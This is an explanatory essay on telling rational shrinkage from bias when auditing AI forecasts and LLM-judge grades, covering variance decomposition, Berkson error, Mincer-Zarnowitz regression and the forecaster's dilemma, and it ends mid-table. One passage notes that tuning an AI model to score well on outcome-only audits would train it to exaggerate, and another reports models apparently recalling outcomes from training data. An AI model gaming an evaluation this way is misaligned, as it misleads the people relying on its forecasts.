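# Telling rational shrinkage from bias in AI forecasts and grades

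## Why the best forecast varies less than the outcome

Artificial intelligence systems now produce many forecasts and grades. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, estimate the chance that a clinical trial will finish or that a team will win, and they mark essays and other models' answers. Auditors check these numbers against what happened later or against marks from human experts. They often find that the forecasts cluster near the average while the outcomes vary widely. For example, a model might rarely give a probability above 85% or below 15%, although every event either happened or did not.

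A forecaster who makes no mistakes but lacks some of the relevant information will give forecasts that vary less than the outcomes, sometimes much less. This matters when interpreting the results of Prophet Arena, a benchmark that scores LLMs on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, where the price of a contract serves as the crowd's probability for an event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, plotted each model's probability against the price for markets that resolved to Yes. Most models gave lower probabilities than the market, especially where the price was close to certainty, and the paper attributed this to "systematic conservatism". That diagnosis may be right, but missing information could also produce this pattern.

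### Terms

A forecast here is a person's or program's numerical estimate of a quantity, made before knowing its value. Grades count as forecasts because an AI judge's mark for an essay estimates the mark a human expert would give. For a yes/no event, the forecast is a probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The *conditional mean* is the average outcome across all the cases that look the same to the forecaster. Suppose a weather service knows only that the barometer is falling, and it rains on 70% of such days. Its conditional mean is 0.7 on each of those days. A service with radar can split them into wetter and drier groups, so it has different conditional means for the same days.

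*Variance* measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it is in the original units. *Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their own means) divided by the product of their standard deviations.

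A forecaster has good *calibration* if the outcomes average 0.7 in the cases where the forecast was 0.7, and likewise for every other value. Across the full set of 1,367 events, the five LLMs that *LLM-as-a-Prophet* highlights had average calibration errors of 0.041 to 0.067, while the market's was 0.069. This complicates the Prophet Arena finding, because it makes the market price a doubtful standard for how extreme a model's forecasts should be. The models may still be too conservative, since an average calibration error has no direction and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* measured conservatism on a smaller sample of 100 events.

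Finally, *noise* is variation in a forecast that is unrelated to the outcome. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four LLMs for the probability that Phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion, and sent the same prompt six times for each of 150 trials. The answers for a typical trial had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, all of it noise, since nothing about the trial changed between runs. But for 21% of the trials, the answers from one of the four models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, jumped between 0 and 100.

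### Splitting the variance

Y is the outcome, X is everything the forecaster knows, and the forecast F = E[Y|X] is the conditional mean. The surprise, U = Y − F, is the part of the outcome that the forecast misses.

Sort the cases into groups that share the same information. Within a group F is a single number, the group's average outcome, so the surprises in that group average zero. The same holds in every group, whether its forecast is high or low, which means that F and U have zero covariance. The variance of a sum of two quantities with zero covariance is the sum of their variances:

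Var(Y) = Var(F) + Var(U)

Since the surprises average zero within each group, Var(U) is just the variance of the outcomes inside a group, averaged over the groups. Putting the definitions back in gives the *law of total variance*:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

The first term on the right is the variance the information explains, and the second is the variance it leaves unexplained. The second term cannot be negative, so the conditional mean cannot vary more than the outcome. The two variances are equal only if the information determines the outcome in every case.

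Why should a forecaster want the conditional mean in the first place? Take any other forecast G that uses the same information. Its mean squared error is

E[(Y − G)²] = Var(U) + E[(F − G)²]

because F − G is also fixed within each group and the surprises around it cancel. The forecaster can do nothing about the first term. The second is the penalty for departing from F, and it is zero only when G equals F. This holds whether G is too narrow, too wide or wrong in some less regular way.

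The argument depends on squared error. If an event has an 80% chance and the score is the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, a forecast of 1 has a lower expected error (0.20) than a forecast of 0.8 (0.32). Counting correct calls doesn't reward accurate probabilities either. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives an example in which an event's true probability is 0.6, Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Both call the event for Yes, so both are right 60% of the time. Training or selecting forecasters on correct calls alone would therefore not favor Alice, even though her expected squared error is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

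How narrow should a good forecast be? The *dispersion ratio* is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes. For a conditional mean it has a simple value. Since Y = F + U and the surprise has zero covariance with the forecast, the covariance of F with Y is just Var(F). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

correlation(F, Y) = Var(F) / (SD(F) × SD(Y)) = SD(F) / SD(Y)

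For a conditional mean, the dispersion ratio equals the correlation between forecast and outcome, and its square is the share of the outcome's variance that the information explains. If the information explains 25% of the variance, the ratio is 0.5. If it explains half, the ratio is still only 0.71, and a ratio of 0.9 requires explaining 81%.

To illustrate the 25% case, suppose someone rolls four dice and a forecaster who sees only the first must predict the total. The variances of independent dice add up, so the first die accounts for a quarter of the variance of the total. The best forecast is the value of that die plus 10.5, the average sum of the other three. The forecast ranges from 11.5 to 16.5, while the total can be anything from 4 to 24. The standard deviation is 1.71 for the forecast and 3.42 for the total.

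Now suppose an auditor objects to this and has the forecaster double each forecast's distance from the average of 14, so that the forecasts and outcomes have the same standard deviation. The mean squared error rises from 8.75 to 11.67, which is the error of someone who never looks at the die and predicts 14 every time.

Better information makes forecasts vary more. In an efficient market, stock prices are forecasts of future dividends. LeRoy and Steigerwald (1995), in *Volatility*, explain that the more investors know about those dividends, the more prices should move. Likewise, if two calibrated forecasters predict the same events, the one whose forecasts vary more is better informed. This inference requires calibration, because any forecaster can make their forecasts vary more by exaggerating.

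### Four forecasters

The rest of the discussion uses a small example, a long list of yes/no events. Half of them have an 80% chance of happening and half have a 20% chance. Forecasters can tell which half an event belongs to but can learn nothing else about it. Overall, half the events happen, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

The *optimal* forecaster gives each event its true chance, 0.8 or 0.2. The *hedger* says 0.6 or 0.4, which is on the correct side of 0.5 but too close to it. The *constant* forecaster says 0.5 every time, and the *extreme* forecaster says 1 for the likely half and 0 for the unlikely half.

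| Forecaster | Forecasts | Standard deviation | Dispersion ratio | Mean squared error | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Hedger | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | No |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Extreme | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | No |

The optimal forecaster's numbers satisfy the law of total variance. Its forecasts have a variance of 0.09 and each event has an unpredictable variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which add up to the outcomes' variance of 0.25. The correlation between its forecasts and the outcomes is 0.6, the same as its dispersion ratio.

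The hedger's and the extreme forecaster's forecasts also have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes, because both sort the events exactly as the optimal forecaster does. The hedger's forecasts vary too little for its information, with a dispersion ratio of 0.2, and the extreme forecaster's vary too much, with a ratio of 1. Only the extreme forecaster matches the spread of the outcomes, and it is overconfident, because one in five of the forecasts it makes with certainty is wrong. An auditor who took matching spread as the standard would pass it and fail the optimal forecaster. The extreme forecaster's mean squared error is the same as the hedger's.

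The constant forecaster is the odd case. It has the narrowest forecasts possible and it is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events do happen. Its failing is that it ignores what it could know. From its forecasts and the outcomes alone, an auditor could not distinguish it from an honest forecaster with no information, for whom 0.5 would be the right answer. Rational shrinkage is always relative to information, and with this forecaster the auditor has to find out separately what information was available. (Splitting a score into calibration and information, a method for later, at least makes the missing information visible.)

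Real models come close to both miscalibrated types. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that two Claude Sonnet models became hedgers when the prompt asked for the forecast as a story, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. Models in the same study were overconfident more often than not, so the hedging looks like an effect of the prompt and not a general trait.

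In Fezzi's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave extreme forecasts, answering exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the 675 cancer trials in the test set. Its mean squared error was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 of a constant forecast at the completion rate of older trials. Yet its answers were informative. When Fezzi recalibrated them using a correction learned from other trials in the set, the error fell to 0.148. Most of these trials had ended before the models' training data did, and the models seem to have remembered many of them, so the scores overstate how well the models forecast. Imperfect recall doesn't justify such extreme forecasts, because a model's probabilities should still match how often its recall is right.

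### Two kinds of error

Narrow forecasts look suspicious partly because most people learn about error from measuring instruments, whose readings vary more than the truth. The course slides of Carroll and Ruppert (2002) compare two models of error. With *classical error*, the observed value is the truth plus an error, while with *Berkson error*, the truth is the observed value plus an error.

A noisy thermometer has classical error, which is unrelated to the true temperature, so its readings vary more than the temperature does. A forecast equal to the conditional mean has Berkson error instead. This error is unrelated to the forecast, so the forecast varies less than the outcome, but it is necessarily related to the outcome. For example, the optimal forecaster's forecast of 0.8 or 0.2 is too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. This pattern follows from not knowing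 the future, and any adjustment that removed it would make the forecasts worse.

*Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* (Hyslop and Imbens, 2000) applies the idea to surveys. People asked for a figure they don't know exactly, such as last year's income, may give their best estimate. If they do, their answers behave like forecasts rather than thermometer readings.

Whether a number is a noisy measurement or a prediction matters to anyone who uses it in further analysis. In *Berkson Error*, Arslan (2026) simulated a true score that raises another variable by 0.8 per point. When he replaced the true score with a noisy measurement of it, the estimated effect fell to 0.54 on average over 1,000 simulations, and the 95% confidence interval never contained 0.8. When he used a regression-based prediction of the true score instead, the average estimate was 0.80 and the interval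 contained the right value 96% of the time. The predictions needed no correction because they varied less than the true scores by about the factor their information implied.

This can give biased estimates when you predict each of two correlated scores from only its own clue. In that case, Arslan's estimated effects averaged 0.67 and 0.53, while the true values were 0.6 and 0.4. The bias went away once he predicted each score from both clues.

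Shrinkage causes a bigger problem when the prediction stands in for the outcome under study. Hyslop and Imbens (2001) show that when a variable in a regression is recorded as a best estimate, the error causes no bias if the variable is explanatory, but pulls the estimated effect toward zero if it is the dependent variable. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes how this happens with poverty estimates from satellite images. The model pulls its estimates toward the overall average for treated and untreated places alike, which narrows the gap between the two groups and makes an aid program look less effective than it was, even in a randomized trial. Whether to undo the shrinkage depends on how the estimates will be used, because it may be right for predicting each place's poverty and still wrong for comparing the groups.

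LLM outputs can have both kinds of error at once. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) treats a model's output as a prediction from the available data plus measurement noise, and cites the idiosyncratic output of ChatGPT and Claude as examples. The two errors change the spread in opposite directions, so they can hide each other. Adding random noise of plus or minus 0.28, independent of everything else, to each of the hedger's forecasts raises their standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.3, the same as the optimal forecaster's. An auditor who checked only the spread would find no problem. But the correlation with the outcomes has dropped from 0.6 to 0.2, while the dispersion ratio is now 0.6. The auditor can detect the problem by comparing these two numbers, but not from the ratio alone.

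### An old result in economics

Economists encountered this puzzle in the 1950s, when they began comparing firms' expectations with what happened. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, wrote that these studies had found firms' expectations to be, on average, about as accurate as elaborate systems of equations. The expectations also generally understated the size of changes, which looked like a defect.

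Muth proposed that expectations, as informed predictions, are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". He called such expectations rational, meaning to describe firms rather than advise them. On this hypothesis the actual price is the expected price plus an unpredictable error, which is the Berkson form. Earlier researchers had regressed expected changes on actual changes and found slopes between 0 and 1. Muth showed that rational expectations would produce such slopes, because in a large sample the slope approaches the variance of the expected price divided by the variance of the actual price. That is the dispersion ratio squared, or 0.36 for the optimal forecaster above. He credited the observation to John Bossons and Franco Modigliani, who had explained the low slopes as a regression effect. The result removed one reason for thinking that firms weren't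 rational, but it did not prove that they were, since a hedger would also produce a slope below 1.

In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) called a forecast efficient if its errors are uncorrelated with the forecast itself, which one can check by regressing outcomes on forecasts. If a forecast of changes is efficient, the variance of the actual changes equals the variance of the predicted changes plus the variance of the errors. Good forecasts therefore underestimate changes, which Mincer and Zarnowitz attributed to incomplete information. They added that bad forecasts can underestimate changes too.

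Mincer and Zarnowitz studied forecasts for 1953 to 1963 by business economists, banks, corporations and financial magazines. In six of nine comparisons, the predicted changes varied more than the actual ones. For one set of forecasts of US gross national product, the standard deviation was 17.0 billion dollars for the predicted changes and 14.1 billion for the actual changes. Mincer and Zarnowitz suspected that errors in the preliminary figures the forecasters started from had inflated the spread of the predicted changes. Despite this wider spread, forecasters underestimated 43 of 64 increases in national product, because their caution about growth in a growing economy made their forecasts too low on average. A count of underestimates therefore cannot show whether forecasts are too low on average or vary too little.

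One of their series, a set of forecasts of industrial production, does look too narrow. Its dispersion ratio was 0.58 (5.0 index points against 8.6), while its correlation with the actual changes was about 0.75. An efficient forecaster with that correlation would have predicted bigger swings. With only eleven years of data, chance could easily account for the gap.

Paul Samuelson later stated the general conclusion in the title of a 1976 paper, *Optimality of Sluggish Predictors under Ergodic Probabilities*. (An ergodic process is, roughly, one whose long-run behavior does not depend on where it started.) *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) describes the shrinkage of ordinary regression predictions as a "fundamental yet largely overlooked property" and calls it "conditional prediction bias". "Conditional" here means conditional on the outcome: the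 predictions are too low on average for cases that turned out high, and too high for cases that turned out low. This is true of every conditional mean with incomplete information, including the optimal forecaster's 0.8 and 0.2, even though those forecasts are exactly right on average when one sorts the cases by forecast.

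## Grouping cases by outcome or by forecast gives opposite verdicts

Suppose an auditor checks the optimal forecaster by collecting the events that happened and averaging their forecasts. Out of every 100 events in the running example, 50 happen. Of these, 40 come from the likely half, with forecasts of 0.8, and 10 from the unlikely half, with forecasts of 0.2, so the average is 0.68. For the 50 events that did not happen, the average is 0.32. The auditor concludes that the forecaster is too timid.

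A colleague sorts the same 100 events by forecast instead. Of the 50 events with a forecast of 0.8, 40 happened, and of the 50 with a forecast of 0.2, 10 happened. Both forecasts match how often the events happened, so they need no correction.

The colleague is right. The events that happened include ten unlikely ones, and nobody with the same information could have picked those out in advance. Many people still find it more natural to sort by outcome. In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) asks what an ideal forecast should have predicted, on average, for a grocery item that sold 1,234 times in a day. The right answer is usually lower than the intuitive 1,234, because a day's best sellers include items that sold unexpectedly well. A forecast of expected sales is always above zero, so even the best forecaster over-forecasts every item that sells nothing.

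The two methods give these results for the four forecasters:

| Forecaster | Average forecast, events that happened | Average forecast, events that did not | How often events happened at the higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.68 | 0.32 | 80%, forecast 0.8 |
| Hedger | 0.56 | 0.44 | 80%, forecast 0.6 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50%, forecast 0.5 |
| Extreme | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80%, forecast 1 |

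An auditor who groups cases by outcome would rank the extreme forecaster first and still find it slightly too cautious, even though its forecasts cannot be any more extreme. Only the last column shows that the extreme forecaster is overconfident and that the hedger is too cautious.

### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, started from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which gives the frequency of each combination. For the optimal forecaster it consists of four numbers: 40% of all events had a forecast of 0.8 and happened, 10% had 0.8 and did not happen, 10% had 0.2 and happened, and 40% had 0.2 and did not happen. Murphy and Winkler factored this distribution in two ways. With f for the forecast and y for the outcome, they are:

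p(f, y) = p(y | f) × p(f)

p(f, y) = p(f | y) × p(y)

The vertical bar means "among cases with". The top line, the *calibration-refinement factorization*, combines the outcomes at each forecast value with how often the forecaster uses that value. The bottom line, the *likelihood-base rate factorization*, combines the forecasts given to cases with each outcome with how common that outcome is (its *base rate*).

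Either product gives back the whole distribution. Audits go wrong when they use p(f | y) alone to answer a question about p(y | f). Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella knows the forecast and wants to know how often it rains after such a forecast, which is p(y | f). p(f | y) measures how well the forecasts separate events from non-events, which *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) calls discrimination.

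A forecaster can discriminate perfectly and still give the wrong numbers. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines a market analyst who is wrong in a consistent way: a stock always rises when he gives it a 20% chance of rising and never rises when he gives it 70%. A smart investor would hire him and bet on the opposite of what he forecasts.

### Why less accurate forecasters look more compressed

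The *reverse slope* puts a number on the apparent timidity. It is the slope of the best-fitting straight line when forecasts are regressed on outcomes:

reverse slope = Cov(F, Y) / Var(Y)

Muth's low slopes for firms' expectations were reverse slopes, which come from regressing the forecast F on the outcome Y. He showed that when the forecast is a conditional mean, this slope is Var(F)/Var(Y), which equals R², the share of the outcome's variance that the information explains.

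Yes/no events form only two outcome groups, so the line runs through both group averages. Yates points out that the slope is therefore the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for those that did not. For the optimal forecaster this is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which equals its R². If half of the events happen, an unbiased forecaster with an R² of 0.1 would average 0.55 on the events that happened and 0.45 on the rest. By this measure, the less information a forecaster has, the more compressed its forecasts look, even if it is unbiased.

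The four dice give the same result for a numerical forecast. Among rolls that total 20, each die averages 5, so a forecaster who saw only the first die will have predicted 15.5 on average, which is 4.5 too low.

Real forecasts can come close to this pattern. Brown reports on two experienced forecasters who gave probabilities of aircraft icing near large US cities. Their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead averaged 0.59 when icing occurred and 0.45 when it did not. That looks feeble, but the standard deviations (0.18 for the forecasts, 0.50 for the outcomes) imply a variance ratio of 0.13, and the gap between the averages is 0.14. For an efficient forecaster the two should be equal. The forecasts for 1 to 8 hours ahead had a wider gap, 0.29, with a variance ratio of 0.27. So the longer-range forecasts look more compressed because the forecasters knew less. (The short-range forecasts did have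 a different fault, since they averaged 0.46 when icing occurred 35% of the time.)

Forecasts can also vary too much even when the gap is small, and an auditor may mistake them for timid ones. Yates asked 38 people at two Michigan universities for the probability that the home team would win each of 20 college basketball games. Their average gap was only 0.074, but the variance of their forecasts averaged 0.038, or 17% of the variance of the outcomes. Efficient forecasts with that much variance would have had a gap of 0.17, so these forecasts varied more than the forecasters' knowledge justified. Most of the forecasters would have scored better by giving the home team's overall winning rate every time, if they had known it.

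Medical statisticians use the same gap, which they call the Yates slope, to measure information. When they add a new biomarker to a model of disease risk, they may check how much the gap widens, as *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* describes. The gap measures information only if the models are calibrated. For example, the extreme forecaster has a gap of 0.6 but has no more information than the optimal one.

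Missing information could explain the Prophet Arena pattern in the same way. On markets that resolved to Yes, a less informed forecaster will give lower probabilities on average than a better informed one, even if both are unbiased.

Grouping by the true probability has much the same effect as grouping by outcome if the forecaster cannot observe everything that determines that probability. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused simulated worlds, asked 24 LLMs what would happen next, and replayed each world many times to find the true probabilities. In a city simulator, they selected 940 questions about events that occurred in at most 5% of the replays. The true probabilities averaged 0.015, but every model's average forecast was higher, ranging from 0.05 to 0.30.

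Some overestimation of rare events was inevitable, because a forecaster who can't tell exactly which events are rare will give many of them too high a probability, and no forecast can go below zero to compensate. In a strategy game from the same benchmark, the correlation between the forecasts and the true probabilities was just 0.19. Calibrated forecasts with that correlation would rise by less than 4 percentage points, on average, as the true probability went from 0 to 1. Lee, Merrill and colleagues warn that a plot of forecasts grouped by true probability does not measure calibration. But the models may also be biased, because the size of the overestimate in the city simulator depended on how the researchers asked for the forecasts, which missing information alone would not explain.

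### The forecaster's dilemma

People often examine forecasts only after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce a general problem. If evaluators look only at catastrophes, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy.

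Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a forecaster can know and unpredictable noise. The knowable part explains a third of the variance, and the outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecast uses the knowable part correctly. The "unconditional" forecast ignores it and always predicts the average, 0. The "extremist" forecast adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast, which makes it far too high. They scored all three on the full set and then on outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%.

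They also scored forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible threshold, the CRPS takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than the threshold, subtracts 1 if it was no higher or 0 if it was higher, and squares the result. It then adds up these squares. Lower is better for every score here.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all | Mean squared error, top 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, top 5% | CRPS weighted toward high thresholds, all |
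|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst on the full set but scores best on the top 5%. This happens because the perfect forecast has an R² of one third, which makes the reverse slope one third, so perfect forecasts for a given outcome average a third of that outcome. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.1, and the perfect forecasts for them average about 0.7, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist adds 2.5, which makes its forecasts 1.1 too high, a smaller error. The dilemma arises where outcomes are hard to predict. If the knowable part explained nearly all of the variance, the perfect forecast would score best on the top 5% too.

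Multiplying the score by a weight that depends on the outcome does not solve the problem. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The weighted score is no longer proper, because forecasters do best by reporting their true distribution multiplied by the weight. If only outcomes above 1.64 count, they do best by reporting a distribution that rules out anything lower.

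As a remedy, Lerch and colleagues discuss keeping all the cases and weighting the thresholds. The last column of the table does this with thresholds of 1.64 and above. The extremist is now penalized for its false alarms on ordinary days, and the perfect forecast ranks first again, only just ahead of the unconditional one. This remedy needs probability distributions, and Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to emphasize extremes when forecasts are single numbers. Weighting may not be worth the trouble anyway, because in their further simulations, statistical tests based on weighted scores generally did no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests based on ordinary ones. Evaluators who want to check calibration can group cases by forecast, as Tichy recommends.

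A forecaster who knows how the audit works has a reason to exaggerate. Tichy's example is a pundit who predicts a financial crisis every year. Nobody checks the forecast in good years, and when a crisis comes the pundit gets television interviews and book sales. In the running example, someone who always forecasts 1 has a squared error of zero on the events that happened, while the optimal forecaster's is 0.16. Developers who tuned an AI model to do well on such an audit would train it to exaggerate, and those who judged a weather model only on record heat or storms would have the same incentive to make it exaggerate.

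### Overconfident and underconfident at once

Psychologists studying how people revise their opinions looked at the probabilities people stated for each objective probability, and generally found them too conservative. Calibration researchers looked at how often people were right at each level of stated confidence, and generally found them overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalyzed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. It then reproduced both effects with a model in which each answer is a person's true judgment altered by random error.

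To see how this can happen, suppose the optimal forecaster in the running example swaps its two numbers on a random tenth of the events, giving 0.2 to a likely event or 0.8 to an unlikely one.

- Among the events with a true chance of 80%, the forecasts average 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The forecaster looks underconfident.
- Among the events with a forecast of 0.8, nine tenths are likely and one tenth are unlikely, so 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of them happen. The forecaster looks overconfident.

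Both calculations are correct, but only the second is useful for adjusting the forecasts. Replacing 0.8 with 0.74 and 0.2 with 0.26 lowers the mean squared error from 0.196 to 0.192. Someone who believed the forecasts were underconfident might instead stretch them to 0.875 and 0.125, so that the forecasts for likely events averaged 0.8, but this would raise the error to 0.211.

This forecaster's only fault is carelessness, so it may be unfair to call it overconfident. Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who explain overconfidence by random error seem to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The distinction matters for a theory of how people think, because trusting one's own judgment too much is different from making random errors. But a person who has to act on the forecasts needs the same correction in both cases.

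### When grouping by outcome is right

Grouping by outcome is the right method for measuring how a judge treats correct and incorrect answers. AI developers often have an LLM judge mark many of a chatbot's answers and then report the share it marked correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge by two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct answers that the judge marks correct, and *specificity* is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. Human markers decide which answers are truly correct.

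Their main example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge will on average report

0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

A chatbot that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The scores are compressed, with a slope of 0.6. Subtracting 0.3 from the score and dividing by 0.6 undoes the compression and recovers the true share of correct answers. This correction is appropriate here because the developers want to know a rate for the whole set of answers. It would not improve the judge's verdict on any particular answer.

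When the share of correct answers changes, so does the reliability of a verdict, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. When this judge marks an answer correct, it is right 75% of the time if half of the chatbot's answers are correct, and 96% of the time if nine tenths are. Suppose developers measured the reliability of its verdicts on a set of answers that were 75% correct, then applied the results to a chatbot that is 50% accurate. They would estimate its accuracy at 66%, while the correction based on sensitivity and specificity would still give 50%. When Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated such changes, their estimate remained unbiased, but the alternatives that rely on an unchanged share of correct answers became biased.

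This assumes that the judge treats correct answers the same way in both sets, and incorrect ones too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of an answer may also affect the judge. A harder exam is another likely problem, because its wrong answers may be both more numerous and more difficult to spot.

Calibration can be the more stable property when the mix of cases changes. If 90% of the events in the running example were of the likely kind, instead of half, the optimal forecaster would remain perfectly calibrated, because events it gave a 0.8 chance would still happen 80% of the time. But its average forecast for the events that happened would rise from 0.68 to 0.78. An auditor who wants to apply results to a new population therefore needs to know what changed. If there are more events of a kind that the forecaster can recognize, calibration should carry over. If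 only the proportion of outcomes changed, and the cases within each outcome group are like the old ones, sensitivity and specificity should carry over.

### A sample balanced by design

Auditors often change the proportion of outcomes by selecting equal numbers of each. Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI judge gives each of 1,000 answers a probability of being wrong, and human markers have found 200 of them wrong. To get a balanced test set, the auditor keeps all 200 wrong answers and a random quarter of the 800 right ones.

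| Judge's probability of "wrong" | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong, full set | Right answers kept | Share wrong, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 20 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 720 | 10% | 180 | 31% |

In the balanced set, the calibrated judge seems to badly underestimate the chance of error at both values. An auditor who adjusted the judge to fit this set would make it worse on the full set. The judge gives an average of 0.40 to wrong answers and 0.15 to right ones in both sets. An auditor who knows the sampling rate can count each right answer in the balanced set four times, which restores the error shares of 60% and 10%.

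Forecasting benchmarks can unintentionally have a skewed mix of outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that some researchers generate questions from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. A calibrated model will then seem to give probabilities that are too low. Some of these datasets also include altered versions of the questions that resolve the other way. That adds events that did not happen, but there is no reason to expect the resulting mix to match what a forecaster would face in practice.

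Developers can create the same distortion during training by giving a rare outcome extra weight. *NEUROCOG-DysNet* (2026) presents a screening model for dyslexia, which 10.8% of the people in its data had. Because of the weighting, the model's probabilities were much too high, and its mean squared error was 0.135, worse than the 0.096 from predicting the base rate for everyone. Giving the two groups equal total weight should multiply the odds of dyslexia by about 8.3, the ratio of people without it to people with it. The reported calibration intercept corresponds to a factor of about 8.8, so the weighting can account for nearly all the inflation. Recalibration cut the error to 0.065 and left the model's discrimination unchanged.

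The mix of outcomes also affects comparisons of accuracy. Yates describes two diagnosticians with mean squared errors of 0.13 and 0.23. Only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. Forecasting the base rate for every patient would have produced errors of 0.09 for the first and about 0.25 for the second. So the first diagnostician did worse than this simple rule despite having the lower error of the two, while the second did better.

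## Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Sorting cases by forecast is easy when a forecaster uses only two values. Most forecasters use many more, which leaves few cases at each value, so auditors usually fit a straight line to all the cases at once:

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

Economists call the regression of outcomes on forecasts the *Mincer-Zarnowitz regression*. Mincer and Zarnowitz chose the forecast as the predictor because it is available before the outcome. They plotted outcomes against forecasts and drew the fitted line along with the 45-degree line, where forecasts equal outcomes.

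The coefficient b is the *efficiency slope*. If a model's probabilities for two groups of events differ by 10 percentage points, the actual frequencies of those events should also differ by 10 points, giving a slope of 1. If the frequencies differ by 20 points, the slope is 2 and the forecasts are too close together. If the frequencies differ by 5 points, the slope is 0.5 and the forecasts are too far apart.

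A forecaster who gives the conditional mean has a = 0 and b = 1, and the usual test checks both conditions together. If the joint test fails, Mincer and Zarnowitz advise testing the average error and the slope separately. The average error alone is a weak check. The hedger's average error is zero, because its forecasts average 0.5 and half the events happen, but its regression line has a = −1 and b = 3.

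Authors disagree on what to call the results. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies the regression to inflation expectations and labels a slope below 1 "underreaction". But a slope below 1 means that differences in expectations are, on average, larger than the differences in inflation that follow, which sounds more like overreaction.

### Correlation divided by the dispersion ratio

The slope of a regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. Since the covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations,

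b = Cov(F, Y) / Var(F) = correlation × SD(Y) / SD(F) = correlation / dispersion ratio

For a conditional mean, the dispersion ratio equals the correlation, so the slope is 1 however narrow the forecasts are. In the running example, the optimal forecaster, the hedger and the extreme forecaster all have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes. Dividing that correlation by their dispersion ratios of 0.6, 0.2 and 1 gives slopes of 1, 3 and 0.6. The slope is undefined for the constant forecaster because its forecasts don't vary.

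The reverse slope is the correlation multiplied by the dispersion ratio, which mixes poor information with needless caution. Dividing separates the two.

The fitted line also gives a correction, which replaces each forecast with a + b × forecast. The hedger's 0.6 becomes −1 + 3 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the extreme forecaster's 1 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Both forecasters end up with the optimal forecasts.

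### Three parts of the squared error

Mincer and Zarnowitz used the regression to split the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × Var(F) + (1 − R²) × Var(Y)

The *mean part* comes from forecasts that are too high or too low overall, and the *slope part* from forecasts that are too close together or too far apart. The *residual part* remains after the linear correction, and only better information or less noise can reduce it.

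| Forecaster | Slope b | Intercept a | Mean part | Slope part | Residual part | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
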